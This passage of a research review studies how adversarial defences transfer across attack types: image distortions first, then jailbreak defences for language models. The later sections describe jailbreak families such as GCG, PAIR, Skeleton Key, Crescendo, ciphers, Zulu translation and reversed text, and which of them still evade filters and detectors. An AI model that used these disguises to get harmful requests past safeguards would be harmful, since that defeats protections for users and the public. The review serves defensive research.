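A second theorem concerns small L∞ changes paired with rotations and translations. The features form a picture-like grid, and x₀ varies around the label instead of being exactly +1 or −1. Since the weak features are all alike, moving them around changes nothing, so the attacker can only gain by hiding the strong feature among them. With N possible hiding places, the average error rate is at least ½ − O(1/√N), so it falls short of one half by at most a constant divided by √N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 places. A model can resist the moves by ignoring all N places, but it then relies on the weak features, which makes it vulnerable to L∞ changes.

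### Training on several distortions at once

Tramèr and Boneh then trained classifiers on real images, combining attacks in two ways. The "avg" method applies every attack to each picture and trains on all the results, while the "max" method trains only on the result that the classifier handles worst. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever of the two attacks works better on each picture.

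| Trained on | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Joint training gave the best results against an attacker who could choose between attacks. Compared with the two specialised classifiers, the "max" classifier lost 5.3 points against L∞ attacks and 3.7 against L1 attacks. Without conflict, a single classifier could have reached 66.2% in the last column, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points. With 1,000 test pictures, chance can shift each of these figures by about three points, but the pair of L∞ attacks and rotations gave a similar result, 65.7% where 71.0% was possible without conflict. The jointly trained classifiers also reached 100% accuracy on their training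 data. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that these classifiers memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

L∞-trained models have remained weak against L1 attacks in later tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. Their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under attacks in the most damaging of several norms than under L∞ attacks alone, and L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to L∞-trained models.

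Joint training did much worse on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Specialised classifiers reached 91.1% against L∞ attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best joint one reached only 52.4% against an attacker free to choose among the three. Part of the reason is a fault called gradient masking. Most pixels in MNIST are fully black or fully white, so a classifier can resist small L∞ changes by ignoring any change below a threshold. Larger changes to a few pixels still fool it, but attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, don't find them because the error doesn't change at all below the threshold.

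Gradient masking can greatly inflate a transfer ratio. Under a gradient-based L2 attack, the L∞-trained MNIST classifier was 78.1% accurate, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.83 from L∞ to L2. When the experimenters added gradient-free attacks, accuracy fell to 11.3%, hardly better than an undefended classifier's 8.5%, and the ratio fell to 0.03.

Even successful joint training may not protect against a mixture of the two distortions. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a weaker rotation with weaker L∞ noise, scaled so that their shares added up to one full attack. Accuracy of the "max" classifier on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes reduced accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Wu and colleagues account for this difficulty in their game by listing every composition of skills separately.

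More recent methods still lose accuracy when the attacker can choose between attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a classifier that sends each picture to a suitable mix of specialised networks. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, it was 28.4% accurate against L1 attacks alone, but 18.2% accurate when the attacker could choose between L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Two earlier methods were 15.9% and 15.2% accurate when the attacker had the same choice. *S2O* (2026) points out that accuracy against such an attacker can never exceed the lowest accuracy against any one of the attacks.

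### Why the transfer matrix cannot represent the conflict

The matrix in the 2026 game has no negative entries, so a defender can cover two attacks completely by allocating 1/α units to each, where α is the minimum self-coverage. On Tramèr and Boneh's task, however, no classifier can cover both attacks completely, whatever resources the defender uses.

Allowing negative entries in the matrix would solve the problem. Suppose the defender starts with the classifier that always answers +1, whose error rate is 50% under both attacks. If training lowers the error rate under L∞ attacks to 5%, coverage of L∞ is 0.9. By the theorem, the error rate under L1 attacks is then at least 95%, so coverage of L1 is at most −0.9. A matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere reproduces this tradeoff exactly.

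The budget can partly represent such conflicts, even when the matrix is non-negative. If the defender starts with a classifier that always fails under both attacks, the theorem limits the two coverages to a total of 1. A matrix without transfer gives the same limit when the budget is one unit. Wu and colleagues also count the lost usefulness of a stricter model among the things that limit the budget. But a second unit would remove the limit in the game, whereas the conflict in the theorem remains whatever the budget.

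On real images, the conflict may not show up as a negative entry. In the CIFAR-10 table, L1 training gives a coverage of 0.53 against L∞ attacks, and L∞ training gives 0.16 against L1 attacks, so a matrix based only on the specialised classifiers would contain positive numbers. For a defender who trained fully on both attacks, adding up the coverages would predict complete protection against L∞ attacks and 0.83 against L1 attacks. The "avg" classifier, which was trained on as many attacked images of each kind as the specialised ones, achieved only 0.64 against L∞ attacks and 0.61 against L1 attacks. L∞ training helps an undefended classifier against L1 attacks but does slight harm when added to L1 training, and a single matrix entry cannot represent both effects.

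### Whether real images behave like the constructed task

The theorem concerns an invented task, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They hypothesise only that today's classifiers learn superficial patterns that share some properties of these distributions. A real picture may well contain a feature that resists both attacks, which the invented task lacks. The loss of about five points on CIFAR-10 is also far smaller than we would expect if robustness to one attack ruled out robustness to the other.

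Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier already trained on L∞ attacks, trained it further on one attack at a time, with three passes through the data for each, and recorded how its accuracy changed under each attack. The resulting table is close to a measured transfer matrix, and some entries are negative. Training on L1, L2 or L∞ attacks improved accuracy against most "semantic" attacks, such as fog, blur and elastic warping, but training on most semantic attacks reduced accuracy against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. The changes summed to −0.355, so losses slightly outweighed gains. Training on pixelation even reduced accuracy against pixelation, which violates self-coverage. These results depend on the starting point, because a classifier that already resists L∞ attacks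 can lose some of that protection during further training.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports larger swings. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on L2 attacks, then only on a spatial warping attack, then only on L∞ attacks. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent after each stage.

| Stage | L2 | Spatial | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
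| Trained on L2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 |
| Then on spatial | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 |
| Then on L∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 |

The second stage had a coverage of 0.54 against spatial attacks, −0.80 against L2 attacks and −0.31 against L∞ attacks. The third stage restored protection against L2 attacks but removed most of the protection against spatial attacks.

Much of this harm comes from training on one attack for too long, which, according to Wang and colleagues, moves the model's parameters away from settings that also work against other attacks. When they instead switched between 21 attacks throughout training, average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 52.9% against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and from 35.9% to 50.7% against the other 18. Their method favours attacks if training on them has recently helped against the others, but choosing attacks at random did nearly as well. Adding more semantic attacks to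 the mix still slowly reduced accuracy against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks.

Real images therefore show milder versions of the conflicts in the theorem, and a defender can avoid most of the damage by training on all known attacks together.

### A bound on the loss under an unseen attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, proved a more hopeful kind of theorem, which limits how much worse an unseen attack can be than the training attack. Let A(x) be the set of altered pictures that the training attack can make from a picture x, and B(x) the set that the unseen attack can make. B(x) must contain everything in A(x), so the unseen attacker is at least as powerful. The classifier first turns a picture into a list of features h(x) and then works out its answer from them. The bound is

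loss under B ≤ loss under A + ρ · σ · V(h, B)

Both losses are averages over pictures, with the worst alteration of each. The constant σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The last factor is the variation,

V(h, B) = average over x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, with x₁ and x₂ in B(x)

For each picture, this is the greatest distance between the features of any two versions that the unseen attacker could produce. The bound follows because the worst picture in A(x) and the worst picture in B(x) both lie in B(x), so their features are at most this far apart. Their outputs then differ by at most σ times that distance, and their losses by at most ρσ times that distance.

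A developer can't calculate the variation under an unseen attack B. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s such that V(h, B) ≤ s(V(h, A)) for every feature extractor h the developer might use, where A is the training attack and s approaches zero as V(h, A) does. If such a function exists, reducing variation under A also tightens the bound for B. No such function may exist, however, and ordinary training gives no guarantee because A(x) then contains only the original picture, so the variation under A is always zero and sets no limit on the variation under B.

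Dai and colleagues prove that, for linear feature extractors that do not stretch some directions far more than others, a linear expansion function exists when A is an attack such as L∞ and B combines A with another attack such as L1. But its slope can be very large. In the earlier example, an L∞ attacker can move the strong feature within a range of 0.08 and an L1 attacker within a range of 4, which is 50 times as wide. No such proof exists for neural networks, but Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 classifier and found that a line with a fairly small slope worked as an expansion function for the pairs of L2 and L∞ attacks they tried.

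The bound is compatible with the conflict theorem because it limits only the difference between the losses under the two attacks. A classifier that always predicts +1 has no variation, so its loss is the same under both attacks, but its error rate is 50%. Reducing variation brings the two losses closer, but the conflict limits how low they can be when they are equal.

### Training with a penalty on variation

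The training method built on the bound adds a penalty to adversarial training. For each picture, the program minimises

loss under the worst change in A(x) + λ · max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, with x₁ and x₂ in A(x)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, the attacker may also use the training attack, and "All" adds a larger L2 attack and a recolouring attack to the choice.

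| Training attack | λ | No attack | Training attack | Larger L∞ | Spatial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The penalty improved protection against unseen attacks without weakening protection against the training attack, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3 points in one case and 10 in the other. Even with the penalty, an attacker who could choose which attack to use succeeded almost nine times out of ten.

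Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training. With a wide perceptual limit, it raised accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% without lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures. With a narrower limit, it raised accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% when the attacker could choose among four other attacks, but lowered accuracy against L∞ and L2 attacks by about seven points each.

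Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be quite loose and may predict the loss under an unseen attack poorly. The bound also applies only to losses that change gradually with the model's output. It doesn't cover the error rate, because a tiny change in the output can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A small gap in the loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in accuracy.

The 2025 work on evolving adversaries removes the condition that the unseen attack must contain the training attack. Its bound uses the classifier's scores for each class and how far they move from those of the original picture:

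difference between the two losses ≤ M · (largest movement under A + largest movement under B) + D

M is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the scores, and both movements are averages over n sample pictures. D allows for sampling error. With 10,000 pictures and a loss between 0 and 1, D is only about 0.014 at 95% confidence.

This version covers pairs such as L2 and spatial attacks, neither of which contains the other. It suggests penalising how far the scores move, both in the first round of training and whenever the developer adds an attack. In the sequence described earlier, the penalty meant that L2 accuracy fell by 8 points instead of 24 during spatial training, and spatial accuracy fell by 14 points instead of 43 during L∞ training. Even before any training on spatial attacks, the penalty raised the L2-trained classifier's accuracy against them from 2.1% to 48.2%.

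The researchers then combined the penalty with rehearsal of earlier attacks and added recolouring as a fourth attack. After about 27 hours of training, the final classifier was 34.9% accurate when the attacker could choose any of the four. Training on all four from the start with the "max" method reached 37.4% but took 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on all the attacks from the start gave better results than adding them one by one.

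## Jailbreak defences tested on attack families left out of training

Every jailbreak carries a harmful request, whereas distortions of a picture have little in common. A defence that recognised the request under any disguise would protect against all jailbreaks, so effort spent on it would act as a hub in the transfer matrix of the 2026 game. Researchers look for such protection by building a defence on some attack families and testing it on others. If the defence does well, it may have learned to recognise harmful requests, or the attacks left out of training may have resembled those in it.

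### Two explanations of failed refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them. The first is competing objectives, where following instructions conflicts with refusing. The second is mismatched generalisation, where safety training misses some forms of text that the model understands, such as codes and rare languages. Vassilev and colleagues divide jailbreak techniques into two groups that match these reasons.

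The two explanations suggest different patterns of transfer. If jailbreaks work because objectives compete, training that gives more weight to refusal should help against every attack that exploits the conflict. If they work because safety training has gaps, training on requests written in one code should protect against that code and perhaps a few similar ones. It would protect more widely only if the model learned to judge requests after decoding them.

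Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use the same division to compare 19 earlier jailbreak detectors. They list nine as working only against attacks that exploit competing objectives, one as working only against attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation, and nine as working against both. The division is rough, though. They list HiddenDetect as working only against competing-objectives attacks, but in their own tests on Llama 2 it was very good at detecting requests translated into Zulu, which exploit mismatched generalisation.

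Early evidence suggested that training against one attack gave only narrow protection. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) released the benchmark HarmBench and a model trained against GCG, an attack in which a program searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The model resisted GCG and similar searches well but did much worse against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

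### Training against one family at a time

More recent results are better. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, describe a defence that works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has a number of attention heads, units that gather information from other parts of the text. AttentionSwitch leaves the model's weights as they are and strengthens or weakens the output of a fifth of the heads while the model processes the prompt. It multiplies each selected output by

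α = exp[log 5 · tanh(q·w/√d + b)]

Here q is a list of d numbers that the head computes from the text at that point, while w and b are learned in training. The factor changes with the prompt but always lies between 1/5 and 5. Training selects the heads and sets their factors at the same time, using only 30 examples: 15 harmful requests with refusals and 15 harmless requests with the model's usual answers.

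In the main experiment, the harmful examples were five plain requests, five handwritten jailbreaks and five GCG attacks. Obidov and colleagues tested the defence on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using 235 new prompts for each of nine attack types. They count six of these types as unseen, but five of the six are gradient-based searches like GCG, so only PAIR belongs to a new family.

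An appendix has a better test, in which all 15 harmful examples came from a single attack family. The table gives the average percentage of prompts that the five models rejected. "Other searches" are the five relatives of GCG. The last column gives refusals of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football.

| Trained on | Plain requests | Handwritten | GCG | Other searches | PAIR | Over-refusal |
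|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 48.9 | 8.6 |
| Plain requests | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 10.3 |
| Handwritten | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 11.1 |
| GCG | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 11.4 |
| All three | 99.7 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 92.3 | 10.1 |

Across all nine attack types, models trained only on plain requests rejected 96.44% of attacks, and models trained on all three families rejected 96.58%. The undefended models already rejected 71%, so coverage was 0.88 in both cases. The difference is too small to matter, because the automatic judge disagreed with a human on about 4% of the answers to harmful prompts.

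The average transfer ratios among plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, GCG and PAIR are all between 0.90 and 1.01, far above most of those for image distortions. Some ratios for individual models were lower, though still high. The ratio from GCG to PAIR was 0.79 on DeepSeek, and the ratio from plain requests to handwritten jailbreaks was 0.76 on OpenChat.

The row for plain requests is the best evidence that the defence recognises harmful requests. The training examples for that row contained no disguises, so the protection against handwritten jailbreaks, GCG and PAIR cannot come from those attacks resembling disguises seen in training.

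The protection may not extend to every disguise, because none of the nine attack types relies on a cipher or a rare language. Handwritten jailbreaks surround the request with a story or instructions, GCG adds characters to it, and PAIR rephrases it. The result is therefore consistent with the competing objectives explanation, but it leaves open whether refusal training can work on forms of text that safety training missed.

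### Where the AttentionSwitch results depart from the matrix

Surprisingly, training that included five handwritten jailbreaks protected less well against handwritten jailbreaks than training that included none (last row of the table). Most of the difference comes from two models. DeepSeek rejected 72.8% of handwritten jailbreaks after mixed training and 93.2% after training on plain requests, while OpenChat rejected 74.0% and 85.1%, respectively.

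The coverage formula of the 2026 game cannot produce this result. If each example takes the same effort, dividing the effort equally among three families should give the average of their separate coverages. Against handwritten jailbreaks, these were 0.87, 0.97 and 0.85, averaging 0.90, but mixed training achieved only 0.74. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the appendix reports only one training run for each single family. The problem also disappeared when mixed training used 60 harmful examples, which raised the rejection rate for handwritten jailbreaks to 98.3%. Perhaps five examples from each family are too few for the defence to learn what they have in common.

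In these experiments, training a defence on an attack family did not always protect against that family, and the result depended on the method and the model. Obidov and colleagues trained ASGuard, an earlier defence that applies fixed factors to selected attention heads, on the same three families. Vicuna rejected 52.8% of handwritten jailbreaks without a defence, and the same share after ASGuard was trained on 60 harmful examples, 20 of them handwritten jailbreaks. On OpenChat, the same amount of training raised the rejection rate from 48.9% to 92.8%, but the model then answered only 70.8% of harmless requests.

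A study that counts only rejected attacks could easily mistake blanket refusal for transfer. After standard fine-tuning on the same 30 examples, models rejected 96.14% of attacks, almost as many as with AttentionSwitch. But they answered only 24.64% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 97.68% with AttentionSwitch.

The GCG and PAIR prompts in these tests were aimed at the undefended models, and even a small change to a model can make such prompts fail. Obidov and colleagues therefore also ran adaptive versions of both attacks against the defence trained on plain requests. Coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.64 for GCG and from 0.88 to 0.64 for PAIR. On Llama-3.1, adaptive PAIR failed 78.3% of the time with the defence and 71.5% without it, so coverage was only 0.24. Much of the protection remains when attackers adapt to the defence, but tests with fixed prompts overstate it.

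### Jailbreaks as combinations of basic operations

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests disguises that change the form of the request much more. It breaks 13 jailbreak methods down into 21 "meta-operations", such as replacing words, translating, reversing text, re-encoding it or embedding it in computer code. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* similarly explained unseen attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills.

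If new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills, a defender can prepare for the 21 operations rather than for each of the 210 pairs and 1,330 triples they form. A defence trained on all the parts of an attack might then do well against it, even if the attack looks new.

Pu and colleagues train a model to reason about a prompt before answering. The model describes what the prompt appears to ask, looks for signs of an operation, works out what the operation may be hiding and then decides whether to refuse. Training has two stages:

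- **Imitation.** The model learns from written examples of such reasoning, based on eight of the 13 methods.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces its own reasoning on prompts made with other methods. It earns a reward for a correct answer and another for consistent reasoning, with a bonus for identifying an operation that is not on the list.

The tests used three methods from the training set and four that Pu and colleagues count as unseen. The unseen four disguise the request as a function call, a database-style query or a series of invented characters, or flip its text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench. It leaves out PAIR, the third method from training, whose success rate fell from 29.8% to zero. The ordinary reinforcement learning column shows training without the bonus. The last row of Pu and colleagues' breakdown repeats the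 figures for Llama, so the last column here uses the Qwen figures from their main comparison.

| Attack | In training | No defence | Imitation only | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (nested scenarios) | Yes | 93.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| CodeAttack (code completion) | Yes | 78.7 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Function call | No | 88.3 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Query | No | 91.1 | 24.9 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
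| Invented characters | No | 93.2 | 27.9 | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| Flipped text | No | 94.4 | 32.7 | 21.8 | 6.3 |

After training by imitation alone, coverage was 0.97 and 0.94 for the two attacks used in training but between 0.65 and 0.85 for the four others. The full method raised coverage of those four to between 0.93 and 0.97. On all three models and both benchmarks, it kept attack success rates below 5% for attacks used in training and below 10% for the rest. Changing the training method can therefore considerably increase transfer between two attacks.

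The gap after imitation probably reflects which attacks the model was trained on, rather than the four unseen attacks being harder to stop. Two of the simpler defences in the same comparison worked about as well on the unseen attacks as on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack. One paraphrases every prompt before the model answers it, which involves no training on jailbreaks, and gave an average coverage of 0.37 for ReNeLLM and CodeAttack and 0.35 for the unseen attacks. The other reminds the model to behave responsibly.

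### How new the unseen attacks were

Pu and colleagues chose their unseen attacks partly by date, using methods published in 2025, and say that the list of 21 operations does not cover them. This is doubtful because the attacks, though they may be new, largely use skills already on the list. The "Reversal" operation closely matches the flipped-text attack. Another operation embeds the request in a different format, such as code or structured data, which is close to what the function-call and query attacks do. The list also includes fictional scenarios, which cover the use of invented characters.

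Pu and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on the operations used in two or three of five jailbreak methods, then attacking it with the rest. Reinforcement learning lowered attack success rates for both the trained and the unseen methods, but the size of the reduction depended on which methods were used in training. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack worked especially well, while training on PAIR and flipped text carried over less.

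Pu and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the attacks. ReNeLLM and CodeAttack both hide a request inside a scenario or map it onto other content, and the function-call attack similarly hides one in a parameter. Flipping text has less in common with the others. Gaps in safety training would produce this pattern, which suggests that a single defence against harmful requests does not cover every disguise equally well.

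Similarity does not explain everything, however. Flipped text was the most successful of the four unseen attacks after every stage of training, even though reversal was on the list. This may be because a model that recognises reversed text still has to reconstruct the sentence before it can tell whether the request is harmful.

The success rates also depend on a strict definition of success. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the answer fully carried out the harmful request, counted as a success. An answer that contained prohibited content but did not fully carry out the request scored 4. A broader definition would raise the success rates, perhaps more for some attacks than others.

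Over-refusal is less of a concern in this study. The refusal rate on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, fell from 15.1% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 11.9% to 6.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models evidently learned to distinguish some alarming wording from harmful intent.

### Detecting jailbreaks without jailbreak examples

A developer can avoid the problem of similar attacks by leaving jailbreaks out of training. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) argues that this is necessary for "steering" defences, which change a model's internal activity to trigger a refusal. According to the paper, existing versions depend on a fixed training set and fail on unseen attacks. It proposes simulating the activity a jailbreak would cause, without using any particular jailbreak strategy.

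The detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built also uses no jailbreaks. It uses a reference set of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones. For each new prompt, at each layer of the model, the detector ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by how close the internal states they produce are to the new prompt's. It then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. This average is 5.5 if they are also the ten nearest prompts overall, and it rises with the number of harmful prompts that rank ahead of them.

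The result is one number per layer, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call this sequence a trajectory. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts across all layers. A jailbreak typically resembles harmful requests in some layers and moves towards harmless ones in later layers, where the model becomes more inclined to answer. A standard anomaly detector learns the trajectories of harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose trajectory deviates from them.

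Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the detector on ten attacks and four models. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random jailbreak a higher suspicion score than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the detector with two earlier ones on five of the attacks, using Llama 2. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state matches that of a typical refusal, and HSF is a small classifier attached to the model's last layer.

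| Attack | Trajectory detector | HiddenDetect | HSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| PAIR | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Persuasion | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Splitting the request | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The trajectory detector averaged 0.94 over all attacks and models, and its lowest score was 0.84, for one attack on Vicuna. HSF's scores ranged from almost zero to 0.98. The trajectory detector's consistent scores support the idea of a shared cause, because it was never trained on jailbreaks and so could not have relied on similar examples from training. Unlike the AttentionSwitch tests, these also included a disguise that relies on a rare language, Zulu. The detector scored between 0.91 and 0.95 against it, so the models' internal states apparently still reflected the harmful content of the translated requests.

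The detector might also have recognised particular requests, because all ten attacks disguised requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that also supplied some of the reference prompts. In a further test on Llama 2, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues changed the source of the harmful references. Across three sets of harmless prompts, AUROC averaged 0.885 with harmful references from AdvBench and 0.884 with those from another collection, SafeRLHF, so familiarity with the requests explains little of the result.

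The share of attacks a detector catches depends on the threshold an operator chooses, which AUROC does not reflect. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, the detector caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, while SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge, flagged 55%. But 200 of the detector's reference prompts came from the same collection as these test prompts, so its rate may be higher on similar prompts from other sources. The detector caught about 75% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 that were adjusted to it, well above the shares for the four other detectors in that test.

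### Recognising the request or the disguise

The harmless prompts in these studies mostly differ from the attacks in form as well as content. The harmless questions in XSTest, which Obidov and colleagues use, and in OR-Bench are written in ordinary language, not in reversed text or inside a jailbreak template. A defence that refused every prompt in an unusual form would therefore do well on both the attacks and the over-refusal tests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* compares refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise, but none of these three studies does.

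The missing comparison matters most for the defence of Pu and colleagues, because its training includes many disguises and the model could learn to treat the disguises themselves as a reason to refuse. It matters less for AttentionSwitch after training on plain requests, which contain no disguises. Its importance for the trajectory detector is somewhere in between. Unusual wording raises the detector's ranks only if it brings a prompt closer to harmful references than to harmless ones, but nobody has shown that harmless requests in Zulu or in a jailbreak template stay closer to the harmless references.

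The attention heads that AttentionSwitch selects offer another way to look for a shared cause. When Obidov and colleagues repeated mixed training from different random starting points, any two runs shared between 71% and 79% of their selected heads, compared with 20% by chance. They did not report whether training separately on plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG selects the same heads. If it does, the three families probably trigger refusal through the same part of the model. If not, the similar rejection rates may come from different mechanisms, some of which might not work against a new attack.

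A defence aimed at harmful content is limited by how well the system can find that content. AttentionSwitch and the trajectory detector both use the internal states of the model under attack, so they can use whatever the model has decoded. A separate filter doesn't have access to those states and may be unable to decode a cipher that the chatbot handles easily.

Such a defence also depends on the kinds of harm in its examples. None of these experiments tests a defence on a kind of harm left out of training, for example by training on requests about fraud and testing on requests about weapons. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues come closest by changing the reference source, but two general collections of harmful requests are likely to overlap in subject. A defence could therefore work against every disguise in these tests and still miss a harmful request on a subject its examples didn't cover.

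## Filters updated from a few observed jailbreaks

The defences in the previous section had to stop kinds of jailbreak that their developers had left out of training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues set an easier goal. They accept that new jailbreaks will get through, and ask how well a developer can block a whole group of them after noticing only one or a few. They chose this goal because attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release.

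The benchmark puts a filter, Llama Guard 2, in front of three older chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The filter checks only the request, and the developer can review the chatbot's answers for successful jailbreaks only after the chatbot has replied. For each of six attack strategies, the defence gets between one and 25 examples of successful attacks. The benchmark then tests the defence on new attacks that use the same strategy and on attacks that use a variant of it, all with harmful requests that were not in the examples.

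| Strategy | Version the defence observes | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the request | Also disguises individual words |
| ReNeLLM | Request hidden in a table or program | Request hidden in a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Pressure on the model to relax its rules | A second kind of pressure added |
| Many-shot | Prompt filled with examples of harmful answers | More examples |
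| Crescendo | Conversation that leads up to the request | The user's messages are encoded |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or numeric codes | Morse code |

The defence observes every one of the six strategies, so the test on variants measures transfer within attack families and not to new ones.

### Five ways to update a defence

All five methods start by generating more jailbreaks, which Peng and colleagues call proliferation. A language model gets one observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a new jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy. Each method then uses the observed and generated jailbreaks, together with ordinary questions from WildChat:

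- Text patterns: a language model writes a search pattern for each jailbreak and revises it until it matches the jailbreak but none of a set of harmless prompts. The system blocks any request that matches at least one pattern.
- A fine-tuned filter: the developer trains Llama Guard 2 further on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and as many harmless prompts, then sets its threshold so that the refusal rate on the training data stays the same as before.
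- A classifier on embeddings: a small model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and a simple statistical classifier learns to separate the two groups.
- Examples in the filter's prompt: for each new request, the system looks up the five most similar jailbreaks and gives them to the filter as examples, without any training.
- A defensive suffix: for each jailbreak, a language model writes a short reminder that makes the chatbot refuse it but still answer a harmless prompt. The system adds the best-matching reminder to each new request.

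### How much protection reached the variants

With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the variants, averaged over the chatbots. The coverages are therefore 0.996 and 0.936, and the transfer ratio is about 0.94.

This ratio probably overstates transfer, because coverage of the observed strategies was already close to its maximum. A thousand generated jailbreaks per strategy may well have been more than was needed to cover them.

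The result looks worse when measured by the attacks that still succeed. The filter left 0.4% of the original success rate for the observed strategies and 6.4% for the variants, 16 times as much. An attacker who can easily switch to a variant will care more about this difference than about the ratio.

The defence was also trained on all six strategies at once, so some protection against a variant may have come from training on a different strategy. The PAIR variant disguises individual words, for example by misspelling them, and so does the observed version of ReNeLLM. The Crescendo variant encodes the user's messages, and the training data included two codes from the Cipher strategy. In the terms of the 2026 game, the 0.936 reflects incoming transfer from all six strategies, not a single matrix entry. Training on one strategy at a time, as Obidov and colleagues did with AttentionSwitch, would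 separate these effects.

The usual many-shot attack never got past the filter, so Peng and colleagues added text aimed at the filter itself, apparently in both versions of the attack. This raises another doubt, because a filter could stop both versions by learning to recognise the added text.

### Why some defences lost more than others

Text patterns also cut the success rate of the observed strategies more than 15-fold with one example per strategy, a coverage of over 0.93. But they lost much more of their protection when tested on variants than the fine-tuned filter did. The classifier on embeddings also lost a lot, while putting examples in the filter's prompt preserved more protection. The fine-tuned filter had the lowest attack success rate on variants. The defensive suffix sometimes worked better against variants than against the observed strategies, which would give it a transfer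 ratio above 1.

These differences make sense given what each method learns. A text pattern matches particular strings of characters, and a request in Morse code shares few of these with the same request in a Caesar cipher. Llama Guard 2 could already classify requests as harmful or harmless before the extra training, so it probably had less to learn from the particular wording. The suffix is a reminder of the chatbot's principles, which can help however a request is disguised.

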